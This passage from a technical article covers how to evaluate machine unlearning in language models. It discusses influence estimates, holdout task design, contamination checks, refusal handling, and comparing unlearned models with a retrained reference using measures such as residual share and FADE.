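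In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that helped with one reasoning question tended to help with others of the same type. The pattern was strongest for slopes. Each factual question, by contrast, relied on a mostly separate set of documents. The pattern for reasoning questions suggests that an evaluator can use a handful of questions to get a fair idea of whether a document in F supports a procedure.

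Searching F for the answers to the test questions would be a much less reliable shortcut. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when the 5 million documents contained it. The influential documents often showed a method instead, as a formula or as code.

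Code was strongly over-represented both among the documents that helped most with reasoning and among those that hurt most. If F contains code, mathematics therefore belongs on the list of candidates, but the gap could go in either direction.

Individual documents usually had much less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the information in the answer. This makes the method hard to use for finding the skills that a whole forget set taught. Adding up the scores of the documents in F assumes that their effects are independent, which is false when F contains copies of the same trace. The effects of different documents can also depend on one another. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* that a body of mathematical knowledge may collapse when one part is missing, and that gradient-based estimates could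 miss such joint effects.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates predict the effects of retraining. Ruis and colleagues removed documents chosen by their estimated influence from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and trained it again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. However, they ran this check on fine-tuning, and their main results concern pretraining. They also chose reasoning tasks on which the models were already at least 80% correct, so the results are weak evidence about skills a model has only half learned.

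Ranking the entire pretraining data for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining the model, which is why Ruis and colleagues used a sample and stopped at about 80 questions. A forget set is usually much smaller than that sample, so scoring only its documents would take less computation.

### Unlearning as a probe

Zhao and colleagues made a model unlearn one dataset at a time, to avoid both retraining and single-document estimates. They inferred that each dataset had taught the skills that deteriorated when it was unlearned. They used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that solved only 16% of GSM8K problems before any unlearning, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

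The method starts with gradient ascent on text from the target dataset. Whenever the model gets worse at predicting other text, the method trains it on a fresh sample of that other text until it recovers, then resumes the ascent. Prediction is measured by perplexity, which is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The process stops when the model's perplexity on the target text rises to the original model's perplexity on the same text cut into pieces and shuffled.

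As a check, they made the model unlearn the mathematics articles in Wikipedia and measured its perplexity on articles about various subjects.

| Subject of the articles | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 | 403% |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 94% |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 21% |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 12% |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 2% |

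The order is what one would expect if training on mathematics had helped most with the subjects closest to it, and it would make a sensible list of candidates. The sizes are much harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues count economics as affected and history as unaffected, but the figures give no reason to draw the line between 21% and 12%. The stopping rule probably also goes too far, because a model that had never trained on these articles would still have learned English and some mathematics elsewhere, and should predict the articles far better than shuffled text.

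They then unlearned 48 datasets in turn and tested the model on 31 benchmarks each time. They conclude that good mathematical texts and code, especially code for algorithms, contribute most to mathematical reasoning. Seventeen of the datasets each covered one algorithm or data structure, such as sorting or binary trees, and their detailed results raise a doubt. The table below compares the original model's scores with the range of scores after unlearning each of the seventeen.

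| Benchmark | Skill tested | Original model | After unlearning one of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (middle school) | Reading comprehension | 40.4 | 28.7 to 33.1 |
| GSM8K | Word problems | 16.5 | 11.0 to 13.5 |
| MBPP | Programming | 17.0 | 6.2 to 10.0 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 12.8 | 0.0 to 6.1 |

Reading comprehension fell by at least seven points whichever algorithm the model unlearned. It seems more likely that the unlearning procedure did some general damage than that code for sorting and code for binary trees both support reading school texts. Unlearning C++ code also lowered the same reading score, to 29.3. Only a model trained without the dataset could settle the question, and Zhao and colleagues left training from scratch to later work.

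Using such results to choose tests for unlearning is circular. Suppose an evaluator runs gradient ascent on F, picks the tasks where scores fall, and then uses those tasks to judge gradient ascent. The method will seem to have removed what F taught, because the evaluator chose tasks on which it lowers scores. This selection leaves out tasks for any skill that gradient ascent failed to remove, and those are the skills holdout tasks should detect.

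If an evaluator used a filter that blocks only the questions in F as a probe, the score on every other task would stay the same, and the evaluator would conclude that the traces had taught the model nothing beyond their own answers. The same filter would then pass the unlearning test, because the evaluator would have no skills to test for.

Probing with a different unlearning method than the one under test helps a little, but methods that share a weakness will fail to reveal the same skills. An evaluator can still use a probe to add tasks to the list, as long as tasks guessed from F's contents stay on the list even when the probe shows no drop. Every task must then show an induced gap between models trained on D and models trained on R.

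## How can a test avoid the forget set and still measure its skill?

A task can show an induced gap and still be a poor test of a skill. If its questions closely resemble those in F, models trained on D may do better only because they have seen similar questions. Using questions further from F lowers that risk, but if they are too far, training on F may no longer help with them. An evaluator therefore needs questions at several distances from F.

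### Five distances from the forget set

The table below starts from the trace that finds the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. Each row is further from that trace than the row above it.

| Distance from F | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded original | Five friends share 7¹⁰⁰ marbles equally. How many marbles remain? | 1 |
| New question from the same source | Find the remainder when you divide 10⁵⁰ by 7. | 2 |
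| Same skill in a new form | Today is Wednesday. Which day of the week will it be in 10⁵⁰ days? | Friday |
| Same skill combined with another | Today is Wednesday. Pick a whole number n from 1 to 60 at random. What is the chance that the day 10ⁿ days from now falls on a weekend? | 1/3 |
| Same skill in another domain | A program moves the first letter of PLANET to the end, 1,000 times. What is the result? | ETPLAN |

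A model can get the reworded question right by recalling a memorised answer, so the question doesn't test capability. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the skill is gone, because the unlearning method may have suppressed this one answer however the question is phrased.

No trace in F gives the answer to the new remainder problem, so a model needs more than a memorised answer to solve it. The model may still solve it without the skill, because it can learn a source's usual phrasing and kind of solution, which help with other questions from that source but hardly at all elsewhere.

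In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found signs that training on part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest without improving the broader skill. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on half of a set of 250 murder mysteries that take several steps to solve. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the stories it had trained on and to 87.3% on the others. On TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%. If the training half had been a forget set, the other half would have shown an induced gap of 21 points.

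The flat TrueDetective score is weak evidence, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge, because random guessing would score about 24%. In programming, by contrast, training on rewritten versions of half the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, raised accuracy on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6% and on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. So a gain on same-source questions sometimes comes with a broader skill and sometimes apparently doesn't, and an evaluator can't tell which has happened from the same-source score alone.

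The weekday question needs the same calculation as the new remainder problem, but its wording doesn't show this. If an unlearned model fails the remainder problem but still gets the weekday right, the method has probably suppressed a type of question and left the skill in place. If it fails both but still solves calendar problems that don't need a cycle, loss of the skill is a much better explanation.

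The induced gap may disappear beyond this distance. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 40 generators of mathematics problems to measure how far training gains transfer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems at a time with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. When a problem combined two skills that the model had practised separately, the gain was usually small, and it was zero for greatest common divisors combined with polynomial roots.

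These results come from a small model trained with reinforcement learning, and a stronger model trained on traces might transfer a skill further. Still, an evaluator who tests only combined skills or distant domains could find no gap and wrongly conclude that F taught nothing transferable. On those tests, a low score from the unlearned model is uninformative if the original model also scored low, but a high score can be very informative if the retrained reference fails.

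Some questions differ too much from the practised problems to test the skill at all. Sun and colleagues also wrote problems on which the practised method fails or becomes unworkable, so the solver has to find another. Accuracy on these mostly stayed near zero after training, and in one case, finding the rank of a matrix, it fell from 70% to 40%. A drop like that would make the induced gap negative.

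### Rewordings and neighbouring facts in UGBench

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduced UGBench to test whether forgetting a fact extends to closely related questions. If the forget set says that Prince Charles's son is Prince William, UGBench can reword the question, replace Charles's name with an alias ("Charles Philip Arthur George") or reverse the relation by asking who William's father is. It can also add a step by asking for the birthday of Charles's son.

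The benchmark covers 13 unlearning methods and includes the right kind of reference, a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. The table below shows results for a 1.3-billion-parameter model on ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. Scores are out of 100 and measure word overlap with the true answer. The prompt in the last column tells the model to behave as if it knew nothing about the subject.

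| Type of question | Retrained reference | Gradient ascent | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 50.4 | 92.4 | 64.8 |
| Reversed relation | 50.4 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Extra step | 49.1 | 98.8 | 81.7 |

Gradient ascent barely changed the answers that need an extra step. On aliases, the prompt came closer to the reference than any other method did, although it changes no weights.

Aliases are a form of rewording. Reversed questions and questions with an extra step go further because their answers differ from the one in F, but they still depend on a particular fact. A question with an extra step also depends on a second fact, so a model may fail it because it has lost William's birthday. UGBench covers much of what an evaluator needs for a forget set of biographies. Applied to reasoning traces, the same approach would produce good reworded questions but would not test whether the model can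 still find a cycle.

### Fresh and generated questions

A question written after training can't have appeared in F word for word. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used this approach to measure overfitting to GSM8K. It introduced GSM1k, a new counterpart, and found that some models scored up to 8% lower on it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the most overfitted families showed strong signs of general mathematical reasoning. An unlearning evaluator can make the same comparison by giving the original model both questions from F and new ones of the same kind. The difference between its scores roughly indicates how much of its success on F comes from memory.

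*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) generates questions from templates, so it can produce many versions of each question and report a distribution of scores instead of a single score. According to *LPDS* (2026), which reuses the 100 templates with longer lists of names and objects, each template specifies the variables, constraints and solution steps, while numbers, names and other details vary. TemplateGSM is a much larger collection, with 7,473 templates written by GPT-4. According to *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026), they yield about 7.47 million problems, or roughly 1,000 per template, with answers that a program can verify.

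But a thousand versions of one template test the same solution procedure, and if F contains one of them, the other 999 are same-source questions. For this reason, Sun and colleagues criticise tests that change only the numbers, and choose parameters that change the route to the answer. The weekday question could be changed in a similar way by inventing a calendar with an eleven-day week, where the remainders of the powers of 10 repeat after two steps (10, 1) instead of six. A model that had memorised the cycle for ordinary weeks would get such questions wrong.

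### Checking for overlap

The simplest check is to search F for word-for-word copies of the test questions, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. A slightly broader check is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Developers often search for shared runs of 13 words to keep benchmark questions out of training data.

Neither check catches much rewording. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. They applied several published filters to such duplicates, and no filter caught more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters caught 10.87% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and 0.57% of those for MBPP.

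They had found these duplicates with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each test question, they retrieved the closest texts in the training data and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among their closest 100 texts. An evaluator should therefore check many close texts for each question, not just the closest one.

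Similarity alone is a poor reason to reject a question. Even above a similarity of 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, only 60% to 85% of the pairs were duplicates. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates brought no real gain on the benchmarks, so discarding every similar question would remove usable ones. The judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs that the researchers had labelled "subset" and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs they considered unrelated. An evaluator should therefore have people check some of the pairs that the judge does not flag.

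Problems that share a template need a separate check. One TemplateGSM template begins with someone selling a number of items to friends in April, at some location, and then more in May. Names, numbers, items and places vary, and the longest run of fixed words in these opening sentences is five ("friends in April at a"). Two problems from this template could have identical logic without sharing 13 consecutive words in their openings. Replacing names and numbers with blanks before comparing the texts makes such pairs easier to find.

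Shared solution paths are harder to avoid, because a test of a skill has to share something with the examples that taught the skill. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if it supplies the insight needed to solve a test problem. By that standard, every good question about cycles counts as a duplicate of a trace about cycles. A more useful rule for holdout tasks is to reject a question if someone could solve it by copying a solution from F and changing the numbers. The weekday question passes because the solver must first recognize that it involves remainders.

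Test questions that overlap with F distort the comparison differently from questions that overlap with R. In the invented scores from the previous section, the original model got 61% of the calendar problems right and the reference model got 44%. The table below shows two unlearned models that both kept the skill completely and still score 61% on clean questions.

| Part of the test | Retrained reference | Unlearned model |
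|---|---|---|
| **Test that overlaps with F** | | |
| 30% that duplicate questions in F | 44 | 0 |
| 70% clean | 44 | 61 |
| Whole test | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| **Test that overlaps with R** | | |
| 40% that duplicate questions in R | 95 | 70 |
| 60% clean | 44 | 61 |
| Whole test | 64.4 | 64.6 |

In the upper half, a filter blocks anything that resembles a question in F, and the resulting zeros offset the surviving skill in the score. In the lower half, unlearning has damaged the model's knowledge from R, as all nine methods did in the *DUSK* experiment. Both models seem to match the reference almost perfectly.

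Overlap with R also makes the induced gap smaller. If a share d of the questions has duplicates in R that let the original model and the reference do equally well, then

measured gap = (1 − d) × gap on the other questions.

With d = 0.4, a gap of 17 points shrinks to 10.2. The comparison is still fair, because the reference is meant to learn from all of R, but the test becomes less sensitive. Scoring the overlapping questions separately solves this and also lets the evaluator check for damage.

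### Faults that look like lost or surviving skill

Questions that are too hard or too easy can hide a difference between models. On problems about greatest common divisors, Sun and colleagues' model scored 3% at the highest difficulty both before and after training. An evaluator can't tell from such a result whether the skill failed to transfer or the numbers were too large. Tasks as easy as the fractions problems in the previous section have the opposite problem. To avoid both, an evaluator can write questions at several difficulties, try them on models from the selection stage, and keep the levels where the reference scores clearly above guessing and the original model scores clearly below 100%.

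Refusals and broken output are easy to mistake for lost skill. To tell them apart, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports accuracy both on all questions and on only those the model answered. One unlearned Llama model got 1.0% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions right, down from 46.6% before unlearning. But it was right on 51.4% of the questions it answered, so it must have answered only about 2% of the full set. Translating the questions into Farsi raised its overall accuracy to 17.8%, which the paper reports as an increase of 1,750%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 46.8%, slightly lower than in English, so the whole increase came from the model answering more often, about 38% of the time.

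UGBench contains a similar case. One method trains the model to prefer replies such as "I do not know the answer", with some training on R to limit the damage. On reworded questions about TOFU's invented authors, the resulting model's word overlap with the true answers was 27.8, below the reference's 35.8. But its average length-adjusted probability for the true answers was 65.4%, compared with 12.3% for the reference. The model appears to have forgotten more than the reference when measured by word overlap, but far less when measured by probability.

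The evaluator should count refusals and broken replies separately from wrong answers. A model may answer only the easy questions, so the evaluator should also report its accuracy on the questions it answered beside the reference model's accuracy on the same questions. Putting a few solved examples from an unrelated subject before each question can encourage a model to answer. If a model can't produce ordinary text, no reasoning test will show what it has kept. One of Doshi and Stickland's models, for example, had a perplexity of over 2 billion on web text, up from 7.9.

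A false gap can also come from the answer format. If every copied trace ends with its answer in a box, models trained on F will learn to do the same. A grading program that accepts only boxed answers will then mark a reference model wrong for writing "It will be a Friday." Longer or more orderly working can also raise scores without adding any knowledge of cycles. Spiesberger and colleagues trained on worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher brought further gains, so part of the improvement on the mysteries may have come from the style of the working. Accepting correct answers in any form prevents the boxed-answer error. Solved examples can show all models the same way to set out their working, and a control task in the same format can reveal any remaining advantage.

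The last fault is to tune the unlearning method on the test. Doshi and Stickland tried various settings and saved versions of most of their models until one scored below 20% on the benchmark for the knowledge they wanted to remove, with acceptable scores on two general tests. Random guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, so a model could hardly get below 20% without often failing to answer. They also note that results varied greatly between saved versions, so a low score could partly be luck. When they put five solved chemistry questions before each biology question, one model's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 39.6%. That was the highest of many variations and probably exaggerates the typical effect, but it shows that the low score reached by tuning was weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. The developer should tune on a separate development set that shares no templates with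 the final test.

### A specification for the copied traces

The specification below is for the developer who must unlearn a rival's reasoning traces. It assumes separate training runs have already shown an induced gap on problems that need a cycle. All the numbers are illustrative, and no study has validated them as standards.

| Task family | Role | Templates | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions from F | Diagnostic | None | 200 |
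| New remainder problems in the style of F | Diagnostic | 20 | 200 |
| Calendars and clocks that need a cycle | Main test | 40 | 400 |
| Cycles combined with probability or counting | Main test | 20 | 200 |
| Cycles of ten or more steps | Main test | 20 | 200 |
| Repeating programs and word puzzles | Secondary test | 20 | 200 |
| Calendars and clocks without a cycle | Control | 40 | 400 |
| Probability and counting without a cycle | Control | 20 | 200 |
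| Long calculations without a cycle | Control | 20 | 200 |
| Programs and word puzzles without repetition | Control | 20 | 200 |
| Questions about short English passages | Control | None | 200 |

Each main family has a control of similar length with the same kind of answer. The diagnostic families help explain a result but don't count towards the verdict on the skill. The secondary family counts only if the original model and the reference differ on it. The developer can tune on a development set of 600 questions made from other templates.

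Every question in the main and secondary families goes through these checks:

1. Discard it if it shares 13 consecutive words with any text in F or R. If the question is shorter than that, discard it if the whole question appears there.
2. Replace names and numbers with blanks, and discard it if at least half of its five-word runs occur in a single text in F.
3. Retrieve the 100 closest texts in F and the 100 closest in R by embedding. Two judge models decide for each text whether changing the numbers in its solution would solve the question.
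4. If either judge says yes for a text in F, discard the question. If either says yes only for a text in R, move the question to a separately scored group that tests for damage.
5. Have people check 100 pairs that the judges flagged and 100 that they passed. If more than five of the passed pairs are duplicates, rewrite the judges' instructions and repeat the check.

The diagnostic families skip the comparison with F, since they are meant to resemble it. Control questions go through all five checks.

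Models from the selection stage then answer questions from every template in the main families. A template stays if models trained on R get between 20% and 70% of its questions right and models trained on D get less than 90% right. Weekday questions come in pairs with different powers, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. This lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 14% to 2%.

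All models receive the same prompt, which includes five solved examples that show how to set out an answer but involve no cycles. Graders put each reply into one of five categories.

| Category | Example for the weekday question | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Friday", in any format | Answered, correct |
| Wrong | "Monday" | Answered, incorrect |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Not answered |
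| Broken | Repeated or meaningless text | Not answered |
| Unfinished | Working that stops before a result | Run again with twice the length limit, then not answered |

For each family, the evaluator reports the share of questions answered, the accuracy over all questions and the accuracy on answered questions. If the unlearned model answers less than 90% of the questions in a family, the evaluator draws no conclusion about the skill from that family, however low the accuracy is.

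Someone outside the developer's team keeps the final questions and runs them once, after the developer has chosen the model to submit. If the developer changes the unlearning method after seeing the scores, the next version needs a test made from new templates.

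## What does a score mean beside that of a retrained model?

Suppose the developer who copied the reasoning traces runs the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the same holdout tasks. Yoon and colleagues give a rule for comparing the scores. If the unlearned model has a skill that the reference lacks, some influence of the forget set remains. If the reference has the skill, unlearning should not suppress it. The unlearned model should therefore match the reference, scoring neither higher nor lower.

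The rule also applies to F's questions. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an unlearned model should get a forget-set example right whenever the retrained model does, which can be most of the time. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions about images. The retrained models got 77% to 85% of the forget questions right without having trained on them.

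They then tried six unlearning methods at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate, most methods pushed accuracy on the forget questions far below the reference's and also lowered accuracy on the retained questions. On their main model, ranking the methods by lowest accuracy on the forget questions nearly reversed the ranking by closeness to the reference. At the lowest rate, where most methods barely changed the model, the two rankings largely agreed.

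*FaLW* (2026) reports a similar overshoot for SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most sensitive to the forget set. After unlearning with SalUn, the model's probabilities on forget-set examples were consistently lower than the retrained model's, even though SalUn also trains on R to limit the damage.

### How much of the gap is left?

The residual share expresses an unlearned model's score as a position between the reference and the original model. (Like "induced gap", the name is only shorthand.) For one task,

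residual share = (unlearned score − reference score) / (original score − reference score).

The denominator is the induced gap. A share near 1 means the unlearned model still scores like the original, so unlearning removed almost none of what F added. A share near 0 means the unlearned model scores like the reference. A share below 0 means it has lost more than F contributed, which is over-forgetting.

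A share above 1 means that the model got better at the task during unlearning. This can happen by chance, but some methods also keep training on R, which may teach the same skill. In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) made a small model fine-tuned on a Harry Potter book forget three characters in turn. With gradient difference, which trains the model away from F and towards R, accuracy at predicting the next token of the retained text rose from 66.3% after the first character to 78.2% after the third. That gain was probably memorisation, since accuracy on another book in the series fell slightly. But if R contained mathematics, the extra training might well raise a mathematics score.

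*Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses a simpler comparison. It divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's, so 1 is a match and a deviation in either direction counts as an error. This ratio doesn't require the original model's score, but it also doesn't show how much there was to remove. An unlearned model with a ratio of 1.05 has failed completely if the original model's ratio was also 1.05, even though 1.05 is close to a match.

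The residual share is unstable when the gap between the original and reference scores is small, because it is divided by that gap. If the original model scores 62% and the reference 60%, an unlearned model that scores 61% has a share of 0.5. A change of two correct answers per hundred would move that share to 1.5 or −0.5. Khan and colleagues excluded one benchmark because the original model got only 18.9% of the forget questions right and the reference 6.2%. With 100 questions, the differences between methods in that range were about as large as the sampling error. They required a gap of at least 15 points, roughly three standard errors, though the right minimum depends on the number of questions and training runs.

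If the retrained model outscores the original, the gap is negative and the values reverse their meaning. Xu, Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on a memoir, *Careless People*, and used half of the book as F. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, the original scored 48% and the model retrained without F scored 50%. After unlearning with their method, which penalises only what F adds to R, the model scored 47%. This is lower than both, but the formula gives (47 − 50) / (48 − 50) = 1.5, which would normally mean that the model had outscored the original.

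The same reversal appeared with GPT-2 Large, the model trained on Harry Potter. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, was 22.6 before fine-tuning, 30.8 after fine-tuning on F and R, and 28.7 after fine-tuning on R alone. Training on the novel seems to have made the model worse at other text, and leaving out a tenth of the sentences reduced the harm. Unlearning those sentences should therefore lower the perplexity, and the paper's method lowered it to 29.9. These differences are small, and another training run might change them.

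Xu, Ni and colleagues treat the reference's score as the target for next-token accuracy, but count a higher score as better on general benchmarks. The two standards agree in their experiment because the reference mostly did slightly better than the original. They would conflict for the copied traces, since the reference should be worse at mathematics. When the gap between the original and the reference is negative or too small, the evaluator should report the three scores and leave out the share.

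### Suppression, a match and over-forgetting

In the invented example below, the developer tried three unlearning methods. The new problems need a repeating cycle, and the control problems do not. All scores are percentages. Every model gave an answer to at least 90% of the new problems and the controls, so refusals on these problems don't explain the differences.

| Model | Forget set | New problems | Residual share | Control problems |
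|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 62 | 1 | 70 |
| Retrained reference | 46 | 41 | 0 | 69 |
| Model A | 2 | 57 | 0.76 | 69 |
| Model B | 45 | 42 | 0.05 | 68 |
| Model C | 9 | 25 | −0.76 | 67 |

Model A has the lowest forget-set score, but its share on the new problems is (57 − 41) / (62 − 41) = 16/21, or about 0.76. It has therefore kept roughly three quarters of the advantage that the traces gave the original model. This is suppression, because the model has learned not to output the deleted answers but can still find cycles.

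Model B matches the reference on all three tests, although it still gets 45% of the forget-set questions right. That score would count as a failure if the expected score were zero.

Model C would rank first if the lowest score on new problems counted as best. But it scores 16 points below the reference, which is as far off as Model A, which scores 16 points above. Since Model C's control score is close to the reference's, the loss seems specific to problems with cycles. Model C lacks an ability that it would have learned from R.

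If Model C had scored 45% on the controls instead, general damage would be the better explanation. General damage can also produce a false match. Suppose a Model D scores 42% on the new problems but only 49% on the controls, 20 points below the reference. It may have kept the whole skill but lost 20 points on every task, in which case it would have scored 62% on the new problems without the damage, like the original. Adding 20 points and reporting a share of 1 would be rash, because damage rarely affects two tasks equally. The new problems therefore can't show how much of the skill Model D kept.

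A control task can reveal damage only if the original model scores above chance on it. In the Harry Potter experiment, plain gradient ascent left GPT-2 Large with a perplexity of about 2 × 10⁴³ on Wikipedia text, so it could no longer predict ordinary English. Yet it scored 25% on MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, while the original scored 23% and the reference 24%. All three scores are at the level of guessing, so MMLU was useless as a control for that model.

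The table below compares the unlearned model with the reference and assumes a clear positive gap.

| Forget set | Holdout tasks | Controls | Likely explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | Match | Unlearning removed little | The original came from an unusually good training run |
| Match or below | Above | Match | The answers are gone or blocked and the skill remains | Further training on R taught the skill again |
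| Match | Match | Match | No remaining influence in these scores | Equal averages hide different answers, or the skill would return quickly with training |
| Below | Below | Match | Over-forgetting of the skill | The model lost the answer format that these tasks need |
| Below | Below | Below | General damage | The controls depend on the same skill |
| Below | Match | Below | General damage hides a surviving skill | The skill is gone and there is separate damage |

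More controls help distinguish between the explanations in the last three rows. For example, if the model fails only where it has to give a weekday, it has more likely lost the format than the skill. For the second row, the developer can give the reference the same extra training on R and retest it. If the reference then catches up, R can explain the higher score.

### When equal averages hide different answers

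Model B's score of 42% is almost the same as the reference's 41%, but the two models could be solving different problems. The table below gives invented results on 100 problems for Model B and for a Model E with the same average.

| Result | Model B | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Both it and the reference are right | 36 | 19 |
| Only the reference is right | 5 | 22 |
| Only the unlearned model is right | 6 | 23 |
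| Both are wrong | 53 | 36 |

Model B differs from the reference on 11 problems and Model E on 45. Two unrelated models with these averages would both solve about 17 problems by chance. Model E and the reference both solve 19, so they hardly resemble each other. Perhaps Model E still solves problems with long cycles because of the traces, and now fails at arithmetic that the reference can do. Sorting the 45 problems by type would test this.

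Two reference models trained with different random seeds might disagree on about ten problems, so the evaluator should measure this normal disagreement before deciding whether 11 or 45 is a lot.

Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can change which questions it answers correctly without changing its accuracy much. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes "flips". Accuracy stays similar because about as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that compression left accuracy exactly the same in 145 of 1,707 cases. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the individual answers had changed between right and wrong.

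In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from correct to incorrect and another 34 went from incorrect to correct. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two models on the same questions, gave a p-value of 1. That result is correct, because the test detects only an imbalance between the two kinds of change. The test cannot show that two models behave alike, so the evaluator should also report how many answers changed.

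The number of changed decisions is not enough by itself either. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends counting these changes, or flips, whenever both models can be run. But it describes two ways of compressing the same model that produced nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K, even though one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. An unlearning evaluator therefore needs both the residual share and the agreement with the reference.

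Khan and colleagues measured how often unlearned models gave the same answers as the reference on questions that no model had trained on or unlearned. Models with lower forget-set accuracy agreed with the reference less often (correlations of 0.91 to 0.95), even among the 170 that still did well on R. Of those 170, 132 were closer than the original model to the reference's forget and retain scores, but only 65 were closer to the reference's probabilities for possible answers to the forget questions. *EFU* (2025) proposes a related measure that an evaluator could apply directly to holdout tasks, the average difference between the unlearned and reference models' predictions on held-out examples.

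Wrong answers can also help show whether a model kept the skill. A retrained model that never learned about cycles might start multiplying out 10⁵⁰, stop partway and guess a weekday. An unlearned model might find the cycle of remainders correctly and then name the wrong day. Both answers count as wrong, but the second model has probably kept the method. A score far below chance also suggests retained knowledge. Random guessing would get about 57 of 400 weekday questions right, so a model that names a weekday every time but gets only five right must be avoiding the correct answers, which it can hardly do without information about them.

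### Scores tied to particular answers

A score can also mislead because of the answers used to compute it. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined TOFU's forget quality, which compares the unlearned and retrained models on a fixed set of true and false answers. ("Reference" in the title means these answers, not the retrained model.) They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, so 0 is the best result.

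One study used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 1% of TOFU. With the reworded true answers that TOFU normally uses, forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. With the original wording, it was −31.05, and the model could still repeat deleted answers word for word. Even −5.03 is a clear failure, since it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, but a developer watching the number rise would have thought the method was working.

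*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a case in which scoring against a fixed answer missed a leak. Word overlap with the true answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the answer's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's reply still contained the private detail in other words.

Cho and colleagues propose comparing everything the two models are likely to say. They sample 100 answers per question from each model and calculate

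FADE = average of log(p_ref / p_unl) over the reference's answers + average of log(p_unl / p_ref) over the unlearned model's answers,

where p_ref and p_unl are the probabilities that the reference and the unlearned model give to an answer. The first term is large if the unlearned model finds the reference's usual answers unlikely. The second is large if it produces answers that the reference would hardly ever give. FADE is zero, apart from sampling error, only if the two distributions are the same.

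One TOFU question asks for the profession of an invented writer's father. Models that have never seen the answer make plausible guesses, but the unlearned models behaved very differently.

| Model | Likely replies |
|---|---|
| Retrained reference | A videographer, a dermatologist in Taipei, a massage therapist |
| Gradient ascent | The word "narratives" over and over |
| Negative preference optimization | Rambling text about hairdressers or electricians |
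| Preference training towards refusals | A refusal, or "civil engineer" |
| Inverted hinge loss | The word "the" over and over |

The reference gave the videographer answer a probability of about 30%. Two more references, trained with other seeds, gave it about 6% and 0.2%, which shows that the probability of a single answer can vary widely by chance. The model trained towards refusals gave the same answer a probability of less than one in a million.

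None of the five methods brought FADE close to the level found between reference models trained with different seeds, and two raised it as unlearning went on. Inverted hinge loss, which lowers the probability of the deleted text, came close to the best possible forget quality when removing 10% of TOFU, but it also produced the replies in the last row. All five methods ran for the same number of passes at the same learning rate, so gentler settings might have done less harm.

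A low FADE is much better evidence than a low score on fixed answers that the unlearned model matches the retrained one. A high FADE is harder to interpret, because a leaked answer, a refusal or gibberish can each cause it. FADE is also awkward for mathematics, where a worked solution may run to hundreds of tokens and small differences in wording add up. Sampling many solutions to each problem and comparing how often each final answer occurs would avoid this, but it would miss differences in the working.

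### Checking the measurement first

All these comparisons can fail because of a fault in the data, the grading or the training code. Khan and colleagues propose checking all three before interpreting any unlearning score.

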